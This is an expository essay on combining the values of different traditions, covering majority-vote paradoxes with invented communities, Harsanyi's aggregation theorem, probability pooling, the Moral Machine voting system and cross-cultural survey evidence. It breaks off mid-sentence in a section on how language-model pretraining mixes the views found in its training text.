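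For yes-or-no judgments, List found a similar condition that lines up the communities instead of the options. It must be possible to arrange the communities in a row so that, for every claim, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. Hill, Coast and River cannot be arranged this way. River is alone in its view of duty, Coast in its view of scope and Hill in its view of the spouse, so all three would have to stand at one of the row's two ends. If Plain, a community that rejects all three claims, replaces River, the row runs Hill, Coast, Plain. The majorities then accept duty and reject scope and spouse, which is Coast's view.

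With an odd number of communities in such a row, the majority answers always match those of the middle community, so the composite is coherent and a real community holds it. The rule guarantees neither result when the communities do not line up, and changing how the votes are counted cannot make them line up.

Another way out is for the communities to vote only on the premises, duty and scope, and derive the composite's view of the spouse claim from the results. Because both premises pass, a child must accept the parents' choice, which two of the three communities reject. This procedure can even produce a conclusion that everyone rejects. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would support this only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions,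 so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has majority support, so a vote on the conditions commits them to it.

The order of decisions matters here, as it did in the circle. Settling duty and then scope gives the composite Hill's value system. Settling duty and then the spouse forces it to reject scope, which gives it Coast's. Settling scope and then the spouse gives it River's. Whoever chooses which questions are basic therefore decides which community wins. Voting on premises also encourages insincere voting, since Coast could prevent Hill's result by pretending to reject the duty claim.

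A third approach is to choose the coherent set of answers closest to the communities' views. The usual measure of closeness is the number of answers on which a set differs from each community's, added up across the communities. Hill's, Coast's and River's sets each total four differences, and rejecting all three claims totals five, so the method produces a three-way tie. If there are seven communities, and three share Hill's views, two Coast's and two River's, the majority views are still contradictory, but Hill's set wins with eight differences, against ten for each of the other two. The composite then requires a child to accept the parents' choice, although four of the seven communities disagree.

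This method keeps the majority answers whenever they are coherent, because no other combination agrees with the voters on more individual answers, as Brams and colleagues proved. But it gives up independence, so the composite position on arranged marriage can change because a community changes its mind about another question.

A composite can also leave some questions unanswered. For the marriage claims, accepting only those that more than two thirds of communities accept would keep the composite consistent. At least one community must accept any three claims with that much support, and that community's view is consistent. In the example, no claim has that much support, so the composite includes no view on parents or marriage. The required share grows with the number of claims that can clash. If ten claims are contradictory together but any nine are consistent, the threshold is more than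 90%.

Someone who wants an answer on every claim could treat any claim without unanimous support as false. Duty, scope and spouse would then all be false, which is coherent. But this rule puts the whole burden of proof on those who affirm a claim, and none of the three communities rejects all three claims.

### How often does this happen?

If each of three communities is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three values, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) produce a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, circles become more common under this assumption as voters and options increase. But List points out that equal likelihood is the worst case. If some rankings are slightly more common than others, then for most plausible patterns the chance of a circle falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Several studies of actual preferences also suggest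 that circles are rare.

In the marriage example, suppose every community shares the view of Hill, Coast or River. The majority answers contradict each other exactly when each camp contains less than half of the communities. If one camp has more than half, the majority answers match its views. If all ways of dividing the communities among the three camps were equally likely, the majority answers would be contradictory in one case out of four. Adding a fourth camp, which rejects all three claims, lowers this to one in eight. Real divisions are not all equally likely, so these figures show only that the contradiction can arise without an unusual distribution of views.

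With only two camps, the combined view is consistent, however bitterly they disagree, because the larger camp supplies all the answers. Contradictions can arise when several groups agree on some claims and differ on others, and none is large enough to dominate.

Traditions with different basic concepts seem more likely than voters in one country to combine into a contradictory view, though the argument is mostly theoretical. List suggests that contradictory majorities may be more likely in diverse groups than in homogeneous ones such as expert panels. Voters who share newspapers and political parties often agree on what left and right mean, which helps their views fall along one line. There is less reason to expect this of traditions that reason from ancestors, scripture or individual rights. The World Values Survey places countries on only two scales, which suggests a good deal of common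 structure, but the guarantee against circular majorities holds only when views vary along one.

The reassuring results about large electorates also help less here, because they concern millions of people. A composite that gives one vote to each country in the survey's seventh round has only 64 voters, and the votes of neighbouring countries are not independent.

Traditions may also disagree about which claims are premises. List and Pettit note that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. Hill might begin with obedience and infer that a child must accept an arranged marriage. Another tradition might begin with a couple's freedom to choose and infer that obedience has limits. Both could answer a questionnaire consistently but would not accept the same procedure for resolving a clash.

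A tradition may lack the concept that a question uses. A community that speaks of a household's honour, and never of a debt that a child owes, has no ready answer to the duty claim. Its answer to a pollster will depend on how the pollster explains the question. Mongin cites work showing that the language in which a group states its claims can affect its collective judgment. The choice of questions can also hide a contradiction. If pollsters had asked Hill, River and Coast only whether a child must accept the parents' choice of spouse, they would have recorded two votes against and one in favour, and found no contradiction.

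## Does averaging how strongly people value things avoid contradiction?

Rankings and yes-or-no answers don't show how much a community cares about each value. Suppose that Hill, River and Coast, whose majority preferences among loyalty, honesty and mercy formed a cycle, also score each value from 0 to 10.

| Community | Loyalty | Honesty | Mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| River | 0 | 10 | 4 |
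| Coast | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 17 |

Each community ranks the three values as it did before, but the totals put honesty first, mercy second and loyalty third. A ranking by totals can't run in a circle, because if one number is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. Independence also holds, since changing the scores for loyalty doesn't affect honesty's lead of 18 to 17 over mercy. A function that gives each option a number in this way is called a utility function, and any weighted sum of utility functions is also a utility function.

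Averaging probabilities also avoids contradiction. Hill accepted all three claims about parents and marriage, Coast accepted only the duty claim, and River accepted only the scope claim. If acceptance counts as a probability of 1 and rejection as 0, the averages are two thirds for duty, two thirds for scope and one third for the spouse claim. These averages are consistent because someone who thought each community equally likely to be right would hold the same probabilities. The contradiction returns only if someone rounds two thirds up to yes and one third down to no. A magistrate can avoid this by leaving the probabilities unrounded until she has to act, then choosing the act with the best expected result.

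*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* considers rules that settle each question separately and preserve any consensus. These requirements lead to a weighted average when the answers are probabilities, but to dictatorship when they are yes-or-no judgments or rankings.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine utilities. He used John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's concept of utility, which measures strength of preference by the gambles that someone would accept. On this measure, Hill's scores of 10 for loyalty, 6 for honesty and 3 for mercy mean that Hill is indifferent between a law that protects honesty and a lottery with a 3/7 chance of a law that protects loyalty and a 4/7 chance of one that protects mercy, because the lottery's expected score is also 6.

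The theorem makes three assumptions, put here in terms of communities:

- Each community ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The composite also ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- If every community is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the composite (Pareto indifference).

The composite's utility for any option is therefore a weighted sum of the communities' utilities, plus a constant. Pareto indifference alone would allow a negative weight, which would count a community's preferences against it. To rule this out, the composite must also prefer one lottery to another whenever at least one community does and none has the opposite preference.

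Under Pareto indifference, the composite's value for an option can depend only on the communities' expected utilities. Suppose the composite assigns 4 to an option that Hill scores at 10 and River at 0, and 6 to an option that Hill scores at 0 and River at 10. A coin toss between the two has an expected utility of 5 for each community and 5 for the composite. The composite must therefore assign 5 to any certain option that both communities score at 5. Because the same reasoning applies to every mixture, the composite's value must change linearly with each community's utility, which makes it a weighted sum.

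The result still holds approximately if the composite sometimes departs slightly from what everyone prefers. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, relaxes the Pareto conditions by a fixed amount and proves that the composite's utility then lies within half that amount of some weighted sum of the individual utilities.

The second assumption is easier to dispute. If two communities want the only site available for a temple, a composite might rank giving it to either one equally and still rank a coin toss higher, because the toss is fair. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this ranking, since a lottery between two equally good results can't be better than either. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the fairness of the procedure should count as part of the result.

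Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem shows only how to represent preferences by a sum and has little ethical significance, because utilities inferred from gambles might not measure how well off anyone is. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from a separate ranking that already judges options without risk by the sum of people's utilities. They prove that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must judge by a weighted version of the same sum. This strengthens the theorem's link to utilitarianism, but the weights can still differ between people.

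### The missing common unit

The weights are meaningless without a common unit. If Hill had expressed the same preferences on a scale from 0 to 20, its scores would be 20, 12 and 6, and the totals would be 25 for loyalty, 24 for honesty and 20 for mercy. Loyalty would win although no one had changed their mind. Adding 100 to all of Hill's scores would raise every total by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged, so the communities do not need a common zero point.

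The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of comparison between people, any of which is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If we can compare units, we can add up the scores. If we can compare levels, we can say whether one community is better off under one option than another community is under a second, and so pick the option with the highest minimum score. In the original table that is mercy, whose lowest score is 3. If we can compare each score with a shared zero, we can minimise the number of communities that fall below it. The choice between honesty and mercy therefore depends on whether we compare units or levels, and neither the survey answers nor the theorem shows which is right.

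A common remedy, called relative utilitarianism, is to rescale each community's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Honesty then wins with about 1.43 points, against 1.40 for mercy and 1.38 for loyalty. But suppose someone adds glory to the list. Hill abhors it and scores it at −90, while River and Coast score it no higher than their least favourite value. Hill's scores for the other three values now all fall between 0.93 and 1, so they hardly affect the comparison. Mercy overtakes honesty by 2.33 to 1.96, although nobody wants glory. Rescaling also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to every community, even if one would suffer a mild inconvenience and another would lose its homeland.

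Some values may not fit any scale. Psychologists call a value sacred if its holders refuse to trade it for any amount of ordinary goods, such as money or comfort. Suppose River will not accept even the smallest chance of losing its burial ground for any amount of wealth. River's preferences can still be coherent, because it can rank options by what happens to the burial ground and use wealth only to break ties. But no ordinary utility function can represent them. Expected utility theory assumes that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. River prefers modest wealth with the burial ground safe to its present life, and its present life to great wealth with the burial ground lost. But no gamble between the two outcomes is exactly as good as its present life, because River rejects any gamble that puts the burial ground at risk.

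If the composite gives the burial ground a very large finite score, it will favor selling the ground at some price, and River will say that the score misrepresents the value. An infinite score would let River decide every question that affects the ground, and if Coast held an opposite sacred value, the sum would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A planner could instead rule out any option that violates a sacred value and average the scores of the rest, but this fails if two communities' prohibitions together rule out every option. Refusals to trade a sacred value may also be less absolute than they sound, since a community that puts no price on human life still builds roads on which it knows some people will die.

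### Averaging beliefs

Traditions disagree about facts as well as values, such as whether harsh punishment deters crime or whether a drought will follow a broken taboo. The simplest way to combine their beliefs is linear opinion pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities they give each event. If the weights add up to 1, the result always obeys the laws of probability, but it can fail to preserve some points on which every community agrees.

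Suppose that two communities both think harvest failure and fever are unrelated. The pessimistic community gives each a probability of 0.9, and so gives both together 0.81. The optimistic one gives each 0.1 and both together 0.01. Averaging gives each event a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.41, but if the events were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.25. Under the average, learning that the harvest has failed raises the probability of fever from 0.5 to 0.82, a connection that both communities deny. This makes some sense if the average represents uncertainty about which community is right, because a failed harvest is evidence for the pessimists. It makes less sense as a summary of what the two communities believe.

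The result of averaging also depends on whether people take new evidence into account before or after their views are combined. Suppose the pessimists give a claim a probability of 0.9 and the optimists 0.1, and then both see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If each group revises its own view first, their probabilities become about 0.97 and 0.31, which average 0.64. Averaging the original views first gives 0.5, which the evidence raises to 0.8. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, discusses methods that give the same answer in either order, a property called external Bayesianity. Geometric pooling has this property. For two communities with equal weight, it multiplies their odds and takes the square root, which gives 0.8 here in either order. But if one community gives a claim a probability of zero, the composite probability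 is also zero, whatever the others think.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way to reach accurate beliefs. They think geometric pooling suits people who have the same information, and a related method that multiplies probabilities suits people with private information.

Private information can even make unanimity misleading. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people drew a white one. Each knows that the number is even only if the other also drew white, so both answer 0.1, and every weighted average of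 their answers is 0.1. But the observer knows that only someone who drew a white ball would answer 0.1, so she can infer that both did and that the number is certainly even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out too. Two traditions with separate histories may be in the same position, each with experience that the other lacks.

### When communities differ in both beliefs and values

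The worst trouble arises when communities disagree about both facts and values. Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions where everyone wants to build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people think their way of life is backward and welcome the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and customs that will sweep that way of life away. The others love their way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

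Let X be the outcome in which the old way of life disappears, and Y the outcome in which it survives. The two groups, A and B, each give not building a value of 1.

| | Probability of X | Value of X | Value of Y | Expected value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | −10 | 8 |
| B | 0.1 | −10 | 10 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's expected value for the bridge is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and B's is also 8, with the outcomes reversed. The averaged view gives the two outcomes equal probability and equal value, so the bridge's expected value is 0. That is less than 1, so the composite view rejects a bridge that everyone wants. Its beliefs and values are coherent, but neither group holds either of them. Unequal weights can produce a worse result. A composite with A's beliefs and B's values would give the bridge an expected value of −8, which is a serious harm.

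No choice of weights solves the problem in general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied procedures that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They proved that if such a procedure preserves unanimous beliefs and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, the group's beliefs must always match those of one particular member.

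Mongin reached a similar result in 1995 without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He required the individuals and the composite to follow statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, under which a person's choices reveal a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. If the composite must also follow every unanimous strict preference, it has to copy either the probabilities or the utilities of one individual. A stronger version of the Pareto principle also covers cases where some people are indifferent. Under that version, no composite exists unless the individuals have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Both results depend on technical assumptions, and relaxing them makes some combinations possible.

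Averaging the groups' final verdicts is one way to respect their unanimous preference. Both groups expect 8 from the bridge, so the average is also 8 and the bridge gets built. But this decision will predictably look like a mistake later. After the bridge opens, everyone will see whether the old way of life survives, and one group will score the result at 10 and the other at −10. The average will be 0 either way, below the 1 it would have been without the bridge.

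Mongin would give up the Pareto principle instead. He calls agreement on a choice without agreement on the reasons for it "spurious unanimity". In his view, a preference alone gives an observer no reason to act, so she must rely on the reasons behind it. When those reasons conflict, as A's and B's do, she has none that favours the bridge. This doesn't mean she should oppose it, and Mongin accepts that her deliberation reaches no definite result. He treats democratic legitimacy as a separate question, because a unanimous decision may be legitimate simply because the people made it. The two groups could therefore be entitled to build their bridge even if no composite of their values recommends it. The difference matters for a value system, which must also guide later decisions, such as whether to keep the bridge open if foreign customs arrive.

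One compromise is to follow unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that under a condition of this kind, the composite's beliefs are a weighted average of individual beliefs and its values are a weighted sum of individual values. The composite may then reject the bridge without violating any principle it accepts. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people sometimes agree on a probability only because each has different private information, as in the urn example. A rule that respects agreed probabilities would then adopt the mistaken probability they share.

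### A system that averaged 1.3 million voters

The computer scientists Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a composite of this kind in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. Each session presents 13 dilemmas with two options each, such as hitting a wall and killing the passengers or swerving and killing pedestrians. Their data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

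They described each option by 23 features, including how many children, doctors or dogs were involved and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each voter, they estimated the 23 weights that best explained the voter's choices, allowing for some randomness in those choices. An option's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. They then averaged all the voters' weights, so that a car could score its options immediately without consulting 1.3 million models. They also proved that if voters' rankings followed the averaged model, the highest-scoring option would be a winner under many common voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count.

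To test the shortcut, the researchers compared its choices with the winner of a Borda count on rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and in 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that the average summarizes the models well, but it doesn't test how well the models describe the voters. Each voter made only about 14 choices, and in a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the estimated models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time. The researchers also acknowledged that many users may have been poorly informed, and asked whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

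Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modeled how such averaging affects a minority. They assumed that everyone within a group has the same weights, and counted how often the averaged weights give the minority's answer when the minority and majority disagree. The minority wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population, and that share shrinks as the groups' views diverge. A minority of 30% wins almost 30% of disputes if the groups agree on five dilemmas in six, about 26% if they agree on half, and about 13% if they agree on only one in six. The minority still does better than under a majority vote on each dilemma, where it would never win a dispute.

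The model also gives every voter's weights the same overall size, unlike the original system. Noothigattu and colleagues assume the same amount of randomness for everyone, so in their system a person who chooses more consistently gets larger weights and has more influence on the average. Their system therefore compares how strongly people value things by how consistently they choose, which may have little to do with how much they care.

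But people may misreport their views to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always report exaggerated weights that make the average match its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. If the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists when the groups are similar in size and hold nearly opposite views. Misreporting is less of a worry for a website whose visitors didn't expect their answers to control any car than for traditions that know a composite will bind them.

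Other rules have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight discourages individuals from lying, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Letting one randomly chosen person decide gives nobody a reason to lie, and the minority's chance of deciding equals its share of the group. Critics find this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person chosen.

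*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, also from 2023, addresses the criticism with voting rules that spread influence over a series of decisions. Since 13 choices are too few to model one person accurately, the researchers built a model for each country. Instead of averaging the models' weights, they had the models vote in 100 rounds of 100 options each. They warned that their results do not show that such models are fit to automate moral decisions. Proportional rules also bring back the question of coherence, because if a minority of 30% wins about 30% of the disputes, a car may save the passengers in one crash and the pedestrians in the next, when the crashes differ only in whose turn it was to win.

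## How far apart are real traditions, and how consistent is each?

Hill, River and Coast are invented traditions designed to disagree, and each has a complete and consistent set of answers. Real traditions may be closer together, in which case a composite would describe most of them fairly well. They may also be less consistent, in which case a contradictory composite would differ less from them.

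### A ranking that most nations share

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for agreement in data that researchers had mostly searched for differences. Respondents rated more than fifty values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi averaged these ratings into ten basic values and corrected for how high each sample rated values overall. The data came from at least roughly representative samples of adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students from 54.

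On average across the 13 nations, adults ranked benevolence (honesty, loyalty and help for the people close to them) first. Universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, tied for second with self-direction. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power followed in that order. The teachers and students ranked the values in nearly the same order.

Because an average ranking may describe nobody, Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ratings with the average of the other nations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The lowest among the 13 nations was Chile's, at 0.80. Weighting eight world regions equally, instead of each nation, did not change the order of the values for teachers or students,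 so the choice of weights hardly matters here, although it decided between Hill and River.

The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa. In every black African sample of teachers or students, the average person put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. The African students' ratings correlated at only 0.73 with the world average but at 0.94 with those of other African nations. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. Noise may explain part of the gap, because the answers did not separate all ten values in six samples, including those from Nigeria, Uganda and Fiji. But noise alone would not make the African samples agree so closely with one another. A composite that ranks self-direction near the top and conformity in the middle is therefore close to the rankings in most nations but not to those in this group.

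Groups whose ratings correlate highly can also have real disagreements. The teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values, with teachers caring more about security, tradition and conformity. If two communities both put benevolence first and power last, their ratings will tend to correlate highly even if they disagree about the values in between. Knowing that almost everyone ranks power last does little to help a magistrate weigh security against self-direction.

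### Agreement about conduct

Agreement on abstract goals might disappear once people judge particular acts. The anthropologist Oliver Curry and two colleagues tested this in 2019 with ethnographic records from 60 societies. They searched for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a display of power.

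This is strong evidence that communities value the same kinds of conduct, but it doesn't show which they put first. When a judge's nephew applies for a post, the judge can help a relative or treat the applicants fairly, and a society that praises both still has to choose. The earlier contradictions arose from how values were ordered and connected, so they could also arise among communities that agree on all seven kinds of behaviour.

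Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary acts in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, they surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. The 150 combinations included kissing in a job interview, laughing out loud in a library and reading a newspaper at the movies. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a scale from "extremely inappropriate" (coded as −2.5) to "extremely appropriate" (2.5).

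The societies ordered the 150 combinations similarly, and Eriksson and colleagues call the variation between societies relatively small. People also objected for similar reasons. The researchers divided the societies into those that put more weight on care, fairness and liberty and those that put more on loyalty, authority and purity. Across the 150 combinations, the share of people who gave vulgarity as the main objection correlated at 0.96 between the two halves. The correlation was 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for behaviour that made no sense.

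Societies that put more weight on care and liberty were more permissive overall. The researchers' scale of this difference ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point went with ratings about 0.28 higher. That predicts a gap of about 0.9 between the two countries on a rating scale five points wide. But the same societies were relatively strict about behaviour that bothers other people, so they are not simply more tolerant.

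More than half of the participants were students, and students in different countries may resemble one another more than the general populations do. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found that the students' averages in 54 societies correlated at 0.98 with those of the full samples. This is only a partial check, because students made up much of the full samples.

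### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Average ratings don't show how much people within a country differ. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared differences within and between countries in three datasets covering about 169,000 people: students and teachers from 67 countries, and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings, which fits the African exception.

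Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, calculated how much of the variation in people's survey answers lay between countries, and how this share differed by subject. They used 243 questions from the seventh round of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. The share would be 0% if every country had the same mix of answers, and 100% if people in the same country always agreed and countries differed.

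The last column of the table translates these shares into a comparison between two countries, one a standard deviation above the average of all countries and the other a standard deviation below it. If answers in each country follow a bell curve, the column shows the percentage of people in the higher country who score above the middle person in the lower one. At 50%, the two countries would be indistinguishable.

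| Subject of the questions | Share of variation between countries | People in the higher country above the middle person in the lower one |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 91% |
| Religion | 26% | 88% |
| Corruption | 17% | 82% |
| Migration | 17% | 82% |
| Economy | 13% | 78% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 74% |

A world average would therefore fall near most countries on science and the economy. It would also be close to most on the importance of family and the qualities that adults want in children, where Palikot and colleagues found little variation between countries. On religion and sexuality, it would be too permissive for some countries and too strict for others. Yet on every question, including those about sex and God, at least half of the variation was between people in the same country.

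These shares probably understate how much countries differ. Misread questions and careless answers add to the differences between individuals but largely cancel out in a country's average. The results do not depend much on national borders, since the same subjects varied most when Palikot and colleagues compared towns, regions or broad cultural zones instead of countries. None of these groups is quite a tradition, and a survey of monasteries might find much more agreement within each monastery.

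A single figure for the distance between two countries is harder to interpret. In 2020 the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues adapted a measure from population genetics that compares the differences between populations with the variation inside them. They applied it to World Values Survey answers, treating beliefs as geneticists treat variants of a gene. One result is a scale of distance from the United States. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, uses this scale for 49 nations. Two countries can be equally far from the United States on it and also far from each other.

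In Atari and colleagues' analysis of 262 survey variables from 65 nations, the two scales that captured the most variation accounted for only 34.3% of it. Countries that are close together on the World Values Survey's two-scale map may therefore disagree about much that the map omits. The result also makes it less likely that traditions can be ordered along a single line, which would have guaranteed a coherent majority view.

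### How loosely opinions hang together

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse studied how consistent individuals are. He used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. When constraint is high, knowing that someone favours lower taxes makes her views on schools and housing easy to guess. Converse compared a sample of the American public with candidates for Congress in 1958. On domestic issues, the average association between opinions was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public, on a scale where 0 means no connection.

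Converse also examined interviews with the same citizens in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, so many people changed sides, with no general movement in either direction, that he thought they had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern. After he allowed for the unreliability of the questions, people's opinions looked much more stable.

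People with low constraint can still hold consistent views. The Californian who approved two environmental bonds and rejected the third was hard to predict, but she did not contradict herself. It is also possible for a loyal party member to be perfectly predictable and accept a contradictory platform. Low constraint matters here mainly because voters whose opinions follow no common pattern can't be ordered from left to right, so a country's majority views may contradict each other even when each citizen's views are consistent.

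People's basic values give their political opinions some consistency. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* found, in two American surveys from 2011 and 2012, that concern for other people's welfare and attachment to order and tradition both shaped opinions on subjects including the economy, race and foreign policy. Values are less closely linked to votes. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen's *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* compared the values of 20,464 people with experts' ratings of the parties they voted for. Values shared 8% of their variance with a party's position on cultural questions and 4% with its position on the economy.

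People's broad priorities are more orderly than their political opinions. Schwartz's theory predicts that some values, such as tradition and stimulation, conflict, while others go together. Schwartz and Bardi found clear evidence of the predicted structure in all 13 of their national samples and in all but six of the other 110. Most people seem to have a recognisable order of priorities but to apply it loosely to particular cases. A composite that gave a sensible ranking of values but erratic verdicts on cases would have the same fault as many of the people it drew on.

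### Patterns, tool kits and quarrels

A tradition might still be consistent as a whole, even if its members are not. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict defended this view in *Patterns of Culture* (1934), comparing a culture to an individual with a more or less consistent pattern of thought and action. She described the Zuni of New Mexico as prizing moderation in everything from ritual to marriage, while Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast gave away or destroyed their property to shame their rivals. If Benedict was right, an average of the two would lose what gives each custom its point, as Cournot feared for an animal assembled from organs of average size. But she admitted that some cultures are poorly integrated.

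In 1986 the sociologist Ann Swidler described culture as a "tool kit" of symbols, stories, rituals and habits, from which people choose what they need to solve a problem. She had interviewed middle-class Californians about love in the early 1980s, and many spoke of it both as a single, decisive choice that lasts for life and as something that grows slowly and takes work. They used each account where it helped, without reconciling the two. On this view a tradition already resembles a mixture, and its members avoid trouble by knowing when to use each part.

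The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued in *The Claims of Culture* (2002) that cultures look like unified wholes mainly to outsiders, who want to understand or control them, while participants know their traditions through competing stories that they retell and dispute. If someone reports that Hill believes in obedience, that may be true of Hill's elders, while its daughters have been arguing with them for generations. A pollster would record the majority's view, and a spokesman might give only his own.

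Vader (2025), in the psychology paper *Cultural Normativity Index*, criticises the assumption that all members represent their culture equally. She draws on an anthropological model in which each person has their own version of their culture. In two studies, of 2,224 and 8,588 people, she measured how closely each participant's beliefs, values and personality matched their society's average.

The survey evidence supports Swidler and Benhabib against the strongest version of Benedict's view, since members of the same society often disagree. But it cannot rule out coherence at the level of the whole group. Priests and soldiers might hold very different values that fit together because each group does a job the other depends on. A survey would show their disagreement but not how their values fit together. This kind of coherence would be hard to preserve in a composite, because averaging would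 blend the priests' answers with the soldiers' and lose the division of labour.

### The nation as a composite

A national average is itself a composite of many people's values, and few citizens are likely to hold that exact combination. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke object to measuring a culture by the values of its average individual, because this hides how compatible citizens' values are. They propose using the whole distribution instead, which would show whether people cluster around the average or split into camps on either side of it, as the voters on the environmental bonds did.

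The shares in the table compare people's distance from their own country's average with their distance from the world's average. On a typical question about science, with every country weighted equally, the average squared distance from the country's average is 91% of the average squared distance from the world's. On a typical question about sexuality, it is 69%. Most of the gap between a person and the world's average therefore remains when she is compared with her own country's average instead. The objection that nobody holds the world's average values is reasonable, but it also applies, to a lesser degree, to the average values of Swedes or Nigerians.

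A culture can be easy to recognise from many answers together even if no single answer reveals it. Suppose a country's average differs from the world average on each science question by as much as is typical. On one question, a citizen would be closer to her own country's average than to the world's about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. On a hundred such questions, the figure would be about 94% if the answers were unrelated within each country. Real answers are related, so the true figure would be lower, but many answers would still identify a country better than one.

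A country or village also has people who use its values, which a world average lacks, and measures of distance don't capture this difference. When loyalty conflicts with honesty, a Hill family can consult an aunt, complain to the elders or go to court, and the decision will affect how the next family argues. Nobody settles such questions for a world average, such as whether its benevolence extends to a second cousin. MacIntyre's idea of a tradition depends on people working out their values in this way.

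Communities' norms also change over time. Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with a survey from about twenty years earlier, which covered 12 of the same behaviours. People had become more accepting of crying in all 22 countries compared, and of listening to music on headphones in nearly all of them. On average, they had become less accepting of flirting and arguing. An average of the old answers would not reflect these changes until someone ran a new survey.

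However, a composite can gain adherents of its own. Delegates from countries including China, Lebanon, France and Chile drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948. They argued over its wording for nearly two years, and lawyers and campaigners have argued over its meaning ever since. Few of the delegates would have written the same document alone, but many people now appeal to it when they judge how governments behave.

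## Does training a language model average values or keep them side by side?

The delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration combined their traditions by arguing over its wording, whereas training combines the traditions in a language model's training text without any such argument. Pretraining, which rewards good prediction, combines values differently from preference tuning, which rewards answers that raters like.

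### Prediction produces a mixture

Suppose that all the training text about parents and marriage comes from two communities. Hill accepts the duty, scope and spouse claims, and Plain rejects all three. During pretraining, the model's penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. If 60% of passages continue with "yes" and 40% with "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of q has an average penalty of

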